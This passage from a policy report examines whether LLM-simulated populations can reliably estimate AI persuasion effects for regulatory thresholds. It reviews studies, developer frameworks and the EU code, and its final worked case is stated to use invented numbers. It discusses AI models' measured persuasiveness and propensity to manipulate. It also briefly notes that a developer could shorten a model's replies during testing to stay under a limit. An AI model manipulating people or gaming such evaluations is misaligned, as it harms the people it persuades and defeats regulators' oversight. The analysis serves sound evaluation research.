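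A relative figure like 85% can mislead because always picking the most common answer, without an LLM, already reaches 75% of the participants' own consistency (59.3 / 79.5). With the newer model, simulations based on the interviews reach 87% (69.4 / 79.5). The relevant range is from 59.3% to 79.5%, and these simulations cover half of it. Simulations based on both interviews and survey answers cover two thirds.

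The simulations were worse at predicting choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Detailed self-descriptions helped the LLM predict what people say, but not what they do with money at stake. A threshold for AI influence on behaviour would need evidence that simulations can predict what people do.

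*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. It used digital twins, which are LLMs that each imitate one real person using that person's data. Each twin received its counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and gave people and twins identical questions. The studies had 1,784 human participants and 164 preregistered outcomes.

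| Information given to the LLM | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one step out of six and the accuracy is 0.83. Adding 500 answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers (0.2 × 0.2). An earlier test of such twins reported a relative accuracy of 88% but did not compare them with simulations that used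 only demographics.

The twins' average answers were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare with the error of a very small survey. If the variance of the answers is 1, the average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n, or 0.1 for ten people. The twins' squared error was about 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.12, so their average was roughly as reliable as that of ten people. Adding thousands of twins would not improve it because the error comes from the model.

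Detailed information helped a great deal in one study and little in the other. The studies used different LLMs, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and none did much better than their main model, GPT-4.1. The difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Peng's participants faced new situations that their earlier answers often didn't touch, and a person's response to a chatbot's argument seems closer to those situations. The twins also did worse on political questions and on questions that invite socially desirable answers, and both are common in research on influence.

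Reactions to social media posts are another outcome close to AI influence. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, a Brazilian press account, describes a study from September 2026 in which 27 LLMs predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 invented posts. The LLMs predicted 70.7% of the reactions correctly, but always guessing the most frequent response would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, the LLMs only had to predict whether people would like or dislike a post. On a measure where 0 means no predictive ability and 1 means perfect prediction, the best LLM scored 0.29, which is better than chance but far from enough to forecast what one person will do.

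### Average effects in experiments

A regulator who wants to know how far a chatbot shifts average opinion does not need to predict each person's response. Errors about individuals may cancel out in the average, and simulated people have done best at predicting averages.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In each experiment, researchers showed different messages to randomly chosen groups of people and compared the groups' answers. The team described invented participants to GPT-4, gave it the same messages and compared the simulated groups in the same way. The predictions for 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which was as good as human forecasts or better. For unpublished experiments, the correlation was 0.90.

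*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and real effects was still strong, but the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the paper. The predictions were less accurate for 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to experts' forecasts. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper *taz*, adds that human forecasters also overestimate effects.

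A simulation's predictions can correlate perfectly with real effects and still be wrong about their size. Suppose four messages shift opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts shifts of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1, and a researcher using the simulation to find the most persuasive message would choose correctly. But a regulator using it to check whether any message shifts opinion by more than 5 points would wrongly conclude that two do.

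*Can AI replace human subjects?* describes using GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychological experiments from leading journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, the overall effects of one factor. Only 19% of its confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values around each estimate, contained the effect size from the original study. When the original study had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a statistically significant one 71.6% of the time. A simulation with this tendency could make an AI system that has no influence look influential.

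Park and colleagues found even larger exaggeration in their five experiments. They measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Simulations based on demographics overstated it by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. Part of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If simulated answers have only 70% of the standard deviation of real ones, d is too large by a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.4, even when the difference between the groups is right. In the experiment with the smallest effect, the researchers could not distinguish the effect among real participants from zero. The demographic simulation produced a significant positive effect, and the simulation based on survey answers a significant negative one. The simulation based on both interviews and surveys correctly produced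 no significant effect, although five experiments are too few to show that it would usually do so.

### Collective outcomes

In a population, people also influence each other. An early simulation of this, *Generative Agents* (2023), placed 25 LLM agents in a virtual town called Smallville for two simulated days. The researchers interviewed every agent at the end to find out whether news of a Valentine's Day party and a mayoral candidate had spread. The town's network density, the share of possible acquaintances that exist, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs. In 1.3% of their answers about knowing one another, the agents made up the acquaintance. None of these measurements compares the simulation with a real town.

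Many later studies have the same gap. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which interacting LLM agents represent people, and records how each team validated its model. Many teams used more than one method.

| Method | Studies | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known social patterns | 20 | Like-minded agents cluster together | Many wrong models produce the same pattern |
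| Comparison with data from people | 16 | Simulated posts against real ones from Twitter or Reddit | The data may not concern the process of interest |
| Judgement by experts, paid workers or an LLM | 14 | Judges rate how believable the agents are | Convincing text is no proof of realistic behaviour |
| Comparison with other models | 6 | Results against those of a rule-based simulation | The other model may be wrong |
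| Checks of internal consistency | 4 | Changing the prompts and watching the network | Concerns the model alone |

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective methods. Some used an LLM to judge whether LLM agents were realistic. Larooij and Törnberg also object to much of the numerical work. Teams that simulate social media often want to learn how a platform's algorithm affects its users, yet they check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. The algorithm's effect depends on when and how users react to each other, and hardly at all on how their posts are worded. The reviewers found that none of the studies had done an adequate sensitivity analysis and that most relied on a single run. They conclude that LLMs make the old difficulties of agent-based models worse, because nobody can trace why an agent acted as it did. The position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from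 LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such audits.

A few teams tested collective behaviour against data. Gao and colleagues compared how information, emotions and attitudes spread among simulated and real social media users. Mou and colleagues compared the average attitude, and how much attitudes varied, on a simulated Twitter and the real platform over time. Yang and colleagues studied the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike on a comment leads others to follow. Their agents showed the effect more strongly than real users did. A simulation that exaggerates how readily people follow each other would probably overestimate how far an AI system's influence spreads beyond the people who use it.

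### Reasons for optimism

The best argument for the method compares it with the alternatives. An agency that has to judge a new persuasive system before release may have only expert opinion, and in Hewitt's archive GPT-4 forecast experiments about as well as pools of people. Bickley notes that combining the two kinds of forecast was more accurate than using either alone. The simulations cost little, and researchers can study harmful messages without exposing anyone. Hewitt's team tested this by asking GPT-4 which social media posts were likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against Covid-19. (Someone who wanted to spread such posts could use the same ranking.)

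Simulations of populations with language models are also improving. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained LLMs on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions aligned 36% more closely with the distribution of human answers in studies outside the training set. Park and colleagues measured eight statistical distortions and found that interviews and surveys reduced seven of them by about half. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Anthis argues that society is changing so fast that social science needs tools of this kind to keep up.

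A regulator cannot correct simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number, even though some of the errors look regular. Simulations overstated effects by a factor of about 2 in Hewitt's archive and 4.9 in Park's experiments, even with the most detailed information. A simulated effect of 12 points could therefore correspond to a real effect of 6 points or of about 2.4, and the regulator could use human data for the case in question to determine which.

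*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies for learning about people from simulations. The first is to improve the simulation until its answers can stand in for human ones, which suits early exploration. The second is to collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation statistically, which gives better grounds for a firm conclusion. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 people talking to a new chatbot, and their views shift by 8 points on average. The developer also has 200 volunteers talk to the real chatbot. Their views shift by 3.5 points on average, while those of their simulated versions shift by 7.5. The simulation overestimates the volunteers' shift by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 4 = 4 points.

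How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. With the best weighting and a very large simulation, n volunteers give the same precision as n / (1 − r²) volunteers without the simulation, where r is the correlation between simulated and real responses. At Peng's correlation of about 0.2, 200 volunteers are equivalent to 208, and at 0.7 they would be equivalent to 392. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when corrections of this kind improve precision and provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between real and simulated participants. On present evidence, simulations seem more useful as a supplement to experiments than as a replacement.

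### Test data in the training data

An LLM trained on an experiment's results can repeat them without predicting anything. In 2023, *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* stated that a simulated experiment should use no earlier data from that experiment, but acknowledged that this is hard to ensure when someone else has trained the model on a huge collection of text.

Peng and colleagues found signs that the twins were recalling published results rather than predicting how people behave. They tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with an option that someone has preselected for them. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published version of the experiment but did not reproduce it in a new version that the researchers had designed. If the twins had learned how people treat defaults, they should have shown the effect in both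 versions. A reviewer who saw only the published version would have mistaken recall for an ability to predict behavior.

The risk that an LLM has memorised the results is greater for averages than for individuals. Journals publish average effects, but individual participants' answers in Park's study are not public, so an LLM is very unlikely to have memorised them. Park and colleagues also removed GSS questions that overlapped with the interviews. The newer model could have memorised the results of their five experiments, however, because the original studies and the replications were published before Anthropic trained it.

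To address the risk that a model has already seen a study's results in training, Hewitt and colleagues checked GPT-4's predictions for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. The same check does not work for later models, because the results are now public. Peng and colleagues have put their data online, which helps other researchers but means that future LLMs may train on it. Because published data cannot reliably validate later models, an agency that wanted to test simulations for years would need a supply of new experiments and would have to keep the results secret until the predictions were in.

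### Changes to the underlying model

Changing the model version can completely alter the result of a validation study. *Can large language models help predict results* reports how well two OpenAI models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

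Newer models are not reliably better at simulating populations. Peng and colleagues got better results from GPT-4.1 than from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In Park's study, the older GPT-4o produced nearly realistic variation in answers from simulated people with only demographic profiles, while answers from Claude Opus 5.5 varied only 70% as much as real ones. A provider's upgrade to a more capable model could therefore make a simulated population less realistic. Bickley points out that providers can also retire a model without notice, which makes studies that used it impossible to repeat.

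A team can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which it can download and keep. The smaller LLM in Park's study that matched 75.2% of GSS answers was open-weight, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer in the economic games. A fixed model also becomes outdated as opinions change. A model trained in 2026 would still represent the views of that time in 2029, when people may be more used to AI systems and either more or less wary of them.

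### Wrong variation and wrong interactions

Simulated people tend to resemble each other too much. In Peng's study, the simulated twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises a review in which most of the studies that checked variation found less of it than in human populations.

This missing variation matters when the harm falls on the few people whom an AI system influences most. Suppose a chatbot shifts people's views by 3 points on average, and the shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. About 4.5% of users then shift by more than 20 points. In a simulation with the right average but only 70% of the standard deviation, about 0.8% do. Among a million users, the simulation would miss about 37,000 of the 45,000 people who shift that far. Park's measurements concern survey answers, and simulated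 changes of opinion may not be compressed to the same degree, but a threshold based only on the average would not detect such an error.

Simulated attitudes are also too strongly correlated with each other. In Park's study, the average correlation between two GSS answers was 0.12 among real people and 0.36 in the demographic simulation. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among real people and 0.57 in the simulation. Using interviews and surveys lowered the simulated figures to 0.21 and 0.38. Real people often hold combinations of views that no party programme would include. A simulated population with fewer such combinations might look more divided at the start, and a message on one topic might shift its views on several others.

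In an interaction effect, the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades one party's voters and annoys the other's. GPT-4 reproduced 47% of interaction effects across 154 psychological experiments, compared with 76% of main effects. Differences between groups are often what a simulation of AI influence needs to capture, because a system may tailor its arguments to each user.

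Errors about individuals can also multiply across a network. Suppose a real person passes on 40% of a shift in their view to a friend, and a simulated person passes on 80%. After three steps, 6.4% (0.4³) of the original shift remains in the real network and 51.2% (0.8³) in the simulated one, so an error by a factor of 2 at each step has grown to a factor of 8.

### Placing the evidence on NASA's levels

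On NASA's validation scale, level 2 allows comparison with a representative system, while level 3 requires agreement with the real system on all important outputs. Because a grade depends on what the simulation is used for, the table gives each kind of evidence two grades, one for predicting the outcome the researchers measured and one for quantitatively predicting how far an AI system shifts a population's views.

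| Evidence | Level for the measured outcome | Level for AI influence | Main obstacle to a higher level for AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers of individuals | 2 | 1 | No data on people whose views have changed after contact with an AI system |
| Average effects in experiments | 2 for ranking messages, 1 for the size of effects | 1 | Predicted effects too large, mostly for single messages |
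| Collective outcomes | 1 in most studies, 2 at best where a team used platform data | 1 | Little data on who influences whom, and too few runs |

Park's comparison has an excellent referent for survey answers because it uses the same people the LLM imitates, which satisfies the level 3 condition for the source of the data. But the simulations did poorly on the economic games and none of the eight distortions disappeared, so the important outputs don't all agree. Level 2 is defensible for questions close to those in the interviews, if the project accepts 72.8% agreement against a ceiling of 79.5%. A reviewer could reasonably refuse level 2 for Peng's new situations.

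The experiments come closer to AI influence, since they measure how messages change answers. They reach level 2 as evidence for ranking short messages in a survey, and might reach a higher level with broader coverage. A numerical threshold also depends on the size of the effects, and simulated effects that are two to eight times too large will often fail NASA's minimum test of overlapping uncertainty ranges. For collective outcomes, a single run gives no uncertainty range, so most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed could not make this comparison.

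All of these grades assume that a reviewer accepts the concept, which NASA checks before any comparison with data. The concept would be that an LLM has learned from human writing how people with different backgrounds respond to things. Peng and colleagues found that the twins tended to know the correct answers to factual questions, whether or not their human counterparts did. This flaw in the concept matters for influence because a simulated person who knows the facts may resist a false claim that would persuade the real one. The error would make an AI system look less dangerous, while the inflated effects in experiments make it look more dangerous, and it is unclear which would be larger. A strict reviewer could therefore reject the concept and give level 0 throughout.

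To reach level 2 for AI influence, a team would need data from people who had talked to AI systems at the strengths and durations the threshold covers. The simulation would have to match the size and variation of their responses, using a fixed model that had not seen the results. Level 3 would also require tests that represent ordinary use over months, include contact between users and non-users, and cover the groups and topics the regulator cares about. Peng's design offers a practical start on level 2. A team could simulate a chatbot's effect on a panel of volunteers whose earlier answers it has, publish the predictions, and only then let the volunteers talk to the chatbot.

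## AI influence thresholds in developer frameworks and EU rules

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards once a model reaches one. Most of these thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks or AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for influence on people, and the European Union expects large developers to set their own, but neither gives a number.

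### Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The 17 April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still classifies the level as exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The framework does not define how large a change must be to count as substantial or how many people a harm must affect to count as severe.

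Google DeepMind runs experiments on people to find out how close a model is to the threshold, using a method it described in March (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or talk to a model without those instructions. They then measure attitudes again and check whether participants act on their new views. They report efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how often the model attempts it). According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company's own experts chose the subject areas where they judged severe harm least remote.

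The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below the level, based on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. A model that reaches the level needs stronger protection against theft, safeguards such as monitoring and account moderation, and a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). Google recommends only moderate security because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

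An internal Google governance body decides whether to release the model. It may consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, so a rival's release of such a model could make Google's release easier to justify.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, including tests by outsiders. In the summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it cannot rule out that, without safeguards, the model would approach three levels, which concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading oversight. The absence of manipulation from this list suggests that the company was less worried about it.

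Google's threshold is not backed by a model of society. An experiment can show that an AI model changes people's minds, but experts have to judge whether this would cause harm on a severe scale. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, a voluntary code helps providers show that they comply with the act. The European Commission's AI Office published the final version of the code in July 2025. In remarks on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the safety chapter's drafters wrote that they had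 assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the code, manipulation includes using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people with important decisions to make. For each risk, the provider must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and reassesses the model until the risk is acceptable. The provider chooses the measure, sets the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, but the AI Office supervises its work.

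artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* names simulations among the methods for evaluating risks, together with adversarial testing and monitoring after release. The word could cover a staged cyberattack as easily as a simulated population, and the overview does not say which simulations would be good enough. The chapter itself, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to using at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer could therefore submit results from simulated people, but because such simulations often get the size of effects wrong, they could hardly rule out a risk conclusively.

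Signatories are still working out the details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at a taskforce meeting, signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and whether to combine companies' forecasts of future capabilities into one industry-wide estimate.

Whatever the size of the model, the AI Act also bans the sale or use of AI systems that rely on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban is binding but, like the code, sets no numerical threshold for the size of the effect.

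### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, issued in late 2023, rated each risk from low to critical. A "high" rating for persuasion meant roughly that a model was as persuasive as people who change opinion across a whole country. "Critical" meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

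The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category and tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counted only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Experiments show that persuasion is measurable, but it fits the last criterion poorly because opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back.

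OpenAI explained that it already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, has safeguards to enforce this, and would rely on these rules and on watching for misuse after release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research, and that comparable frameworks at other companies had never included it.

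The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the threats that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered at the time, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's thresholds concerned dangers of this kind. To deal with political manipulation, Anthropic and OpenAI rely on usage rules and investigate misuse of their products.

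| | Measured before release | Consequence of reaching the line | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Change in attitudes and behaviour, and how often the model manipulates | Safeguards, a safety case and a review before release | Google's internal governance body |
| EU code | Whatever the provider chooses, as long as it is measurable | More safeguards until the risk is acceptable | The provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
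| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Nothing that its framework requires | No line; breaking the usage rules can cost a user access | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, in the comparisons of 2024 and 2025 | Nothing that its thresholds require | No line; breaking the usage rules can cost a user access | Anthropic |

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive current systems are comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

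In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them to agree, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were instructed to persuade by giving information.

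| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | Lead of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
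| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI had an effect of about 13 points. (The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate comparison within one experiment, so that row adds up to a slightly different total.) Researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

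AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so this is weaker evidence than the test of length and speed.

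The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking either to AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The stakes were small, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that votes or large donations may respond differently. Their participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results provide little evidence of how a chatbot would fare when competing with a friend or a family doctor.

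### How long the effects last

In a 2024 *Science* study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. In a much larger experiment on British political issues, led by Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025, roughly 40% of the persuasive effect remained after one month.

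In September, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. In the three political experiments, 2,782 people, about two thirds of the participants, rated the same positions again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but the results held when they adjusted for people who did not reply.

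The political studies suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months by the same proportion each month, about 83% of it would have remained after the first month, twice the share the earlier experiment found. The conspiracy study is different, perhaps because its participants received detailed rebuttals of a belief they had described themselves. The size of an effect therefore depends heavily on when researchers measure it and on the kind of belief.

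### From one conversation to a society

These experiments show what a conversation does to someone who has it. A regulator wants to know what happens to a country in which millions of people use such systems. The simplest bridge between the two is a multiplication:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that remains

If 10% of adults each had one conversation with a system as persuasive as those in the experiments, the average view in the country would shift by 0.10 × 12.9, or about 1.3 points. Ten months later the shift would be 0.10 × 1.9, or about 0.2 points. If only 1% had the conversation, the immediate shift would be 0.13 points, and making the system 50% more persuasive would raise it only to 0.19. Reach therefore matters more than persuasiveness in this example. Hackenburg and colleagues say the same of online content in general,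 because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them.

The multiplication treats each conversation as a separate event, but people may talk to a chatbot every week. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect lasts until the next. The total then settles at 12.9 / (1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points, just after each conversation. If later conversations only restore the effect that has faded, the total never exceeds 12.9. No one has yet run the experiment that would show which case is more accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

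If two campaigns use equally persuasive AI systems on the same voters, their effects could largely cancel, and the country's average view would barely move even though each system is highly persuasive by itself. The effects do not cancel if only one campaign has such a system, or if the company behind the system decides which positions it will argue for. The overall effect also depends on what AI replaces. An hour with a persuasive chatbot might replace an hour of misleading advertising and leave people better informed.

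Outside a paid study, few people will spend 14 minutes on a stranger's political argument, and platforms may block automated accounts. But people pass on what they have learned, so a chatbot can affect someone who has never used it. Averages also hide concentrated harm, since persuading one official to release a dangerous product could matter more than moving a million people by a point.

A simulation of society would have to represent all of these processes at once. The experiments measure one input, the effect of a single conversation, fairly well, and give some information about how that effect fades. The other inputs would have to come from developers' usage records and from long-term studies of people and their friends.

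### A number or a judgement

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that it commits a developer before the result is known, as a goal set in advance does under V&V 40. Google's experts decide what "substantially" means when they already have the test results and a product waiting for release. Mowshowitz, writing about the Argon report, observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the overall picture. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. A number would let outsiders check the decision and compare companies. The EU code already calls for measurable tiers, and the experiments show that researchers can measure persuasion with an uncertainty of a point or two.

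But whether a model meets a numerical limit on persuasion depends on the details of the test. In the British experiments, AI had an effect of about 13 points on a 100-point scale right after the conversation, which would exceed a limit of ten. The same models would have passed with about 9.7 points if they had written at human length and speed, and with 1.9 if the effect had been measured months later. A developer could shorten the replies during the test to stay below the limit. The regulator would have to fix the topics, the instructions to the model, the length of its messages and the date of the second measurement, and each choice would change which systems are allowed.

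A numerical limit on influence also applies equally to harmful and useful influence. A system that talks people out of a conspiracy theory or raises money for children might exceed it. Google's measure of propensity, which is how often a model resorts to manipulation, partly addresses this. A separate measure of accuracy would also help, since the participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

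Those who prefer judgement and monitoring can also argue that opinions shift over months, which gives a company time to withdraw a feature or block an account, whereas an engineered virus could spread before anyone reacts. This is a good argument if someone is monitoring the right thing. A developer can see suspicious accounts on its own service, but it cannot see how users vote or what people do with a model they have downloaded, and opinion polls cannot isolate the effect of AI. Monitoring after release is therefore better at catching organised campaigns than at noticing gradual shifts in ordinary users' opinions.

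The two approaches can work together if the number triggers a closer look and does not by itself block a release. Google's alert threshold already works this way, though Google has not published a figure. For example, a developer could agree to run a longer study, with a follow-up after several months, whenever a new model moves opinions by more than the best existing one. A badly chosen number would lead to an unnecessary or late study, so a regulator could set it from experiments alone. Setting a number that keeps a system off the market because of its effect on society requires an estimate of that effect, which would have to come from a simulation or expert judgement. At present the frameworks rely on judgement.

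## A worked grading of a simulation behind an AI influence threshold

Suppose a regulator wants to replace some of the expert judgement in the current frameworks with a simulation. All the numbers about the simulation and the AI systems in this hypothetical case are invented.

### The hypothetical simulation

A regulator in a country with 50 million adults decides that extra safeguards should apply to any AI system that would change the share of adults supporting a policy by more than 2 percentage points (a million people) within six months of release. Nobody can measure that change before release, so the regulator commissions a simulation with 10,000 agents.

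Each agent imitates one respondent to a national survey. The team gives an open-weight language model the respondent's age, job, region and survey answers, and the model writes what the agent says and rates the agent's support for the policy from 0 to 100. Agents rated above 50 count as supporters. The team links each agent to about eight others, based on published averages, because nobody has recorded whom the respondents talk to. Each simulated week, some agents discuss the policy with the AI system, and all agents discuss it with some of their contacts. The team runs the simulation with and without the AI system and compares the share of supporters after six months. The simulation leaves out rival campaigns and other AI systems.

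In an experiment, volunteers moved 8 points on the 100-point scale after talking to the AI system, while the simulated people moved 16. The team therefore halves every simulated shift. The developer expects 10% of adults to discuss politics with the system, so the average shift across the population is 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points. Agents who have changed their minds also influence their contacts, which adds 0.4 points and brings the total to 1.2. About 1% of agents sit at each point near the middle of the scale, so the share of supporters rises by about 1.2 percentage points.

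The last step depends heavily on how opinion is distributed. In a more divided country, with 0.4% of people at each point near the middle, the same average shift would add only about 0.5 percentage points of support. If the simulated people are less divided than real ones, the simulation will exaggerate the change in support.

### Four contexts of use

The regulator could use these results in at least four ways. The table places each on NASA's criticality matrix.

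| Context of use | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring scenarios | Controlling | Negligible | Green |
| Triggering more tests | Moderate | Moderate | Yellow |
| Setting the threshold | Controlling | Significant | Red |
| Clearing a system for release | Controlling | Significant | Red |

**Exploring scenarios.** Staff look through the runs for ways influence might spread and add them to a list of research topics. The simulation may be the only source of an idea, so the simulation's influence is controlling. But a mistaken idea redirects only a small part of a research budget that the regulator would spend anyway, and no AI system gains or loses permission. This rating holds only while staff use the simulation to add topics. If they also removed topics because it showed no effect, they could overlook a real danger.

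The simulation's estimate is used here to decide whether a system needs more tests. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must run a longer study with volunteers before release, so a false alarm means an unnecessary study and a delay. If it is below, the system still has to pass the ordinary tests, which apply even when the simulation misses a problem. The regulator also has results from a conversation experiment with this system and many with similar ones, so the simulation's influence on the decision is moderate. A strict assessor might call it significant, because an experiment with paid participants is not the system's real environment, but the cell in the risk matrix would still be yellow.

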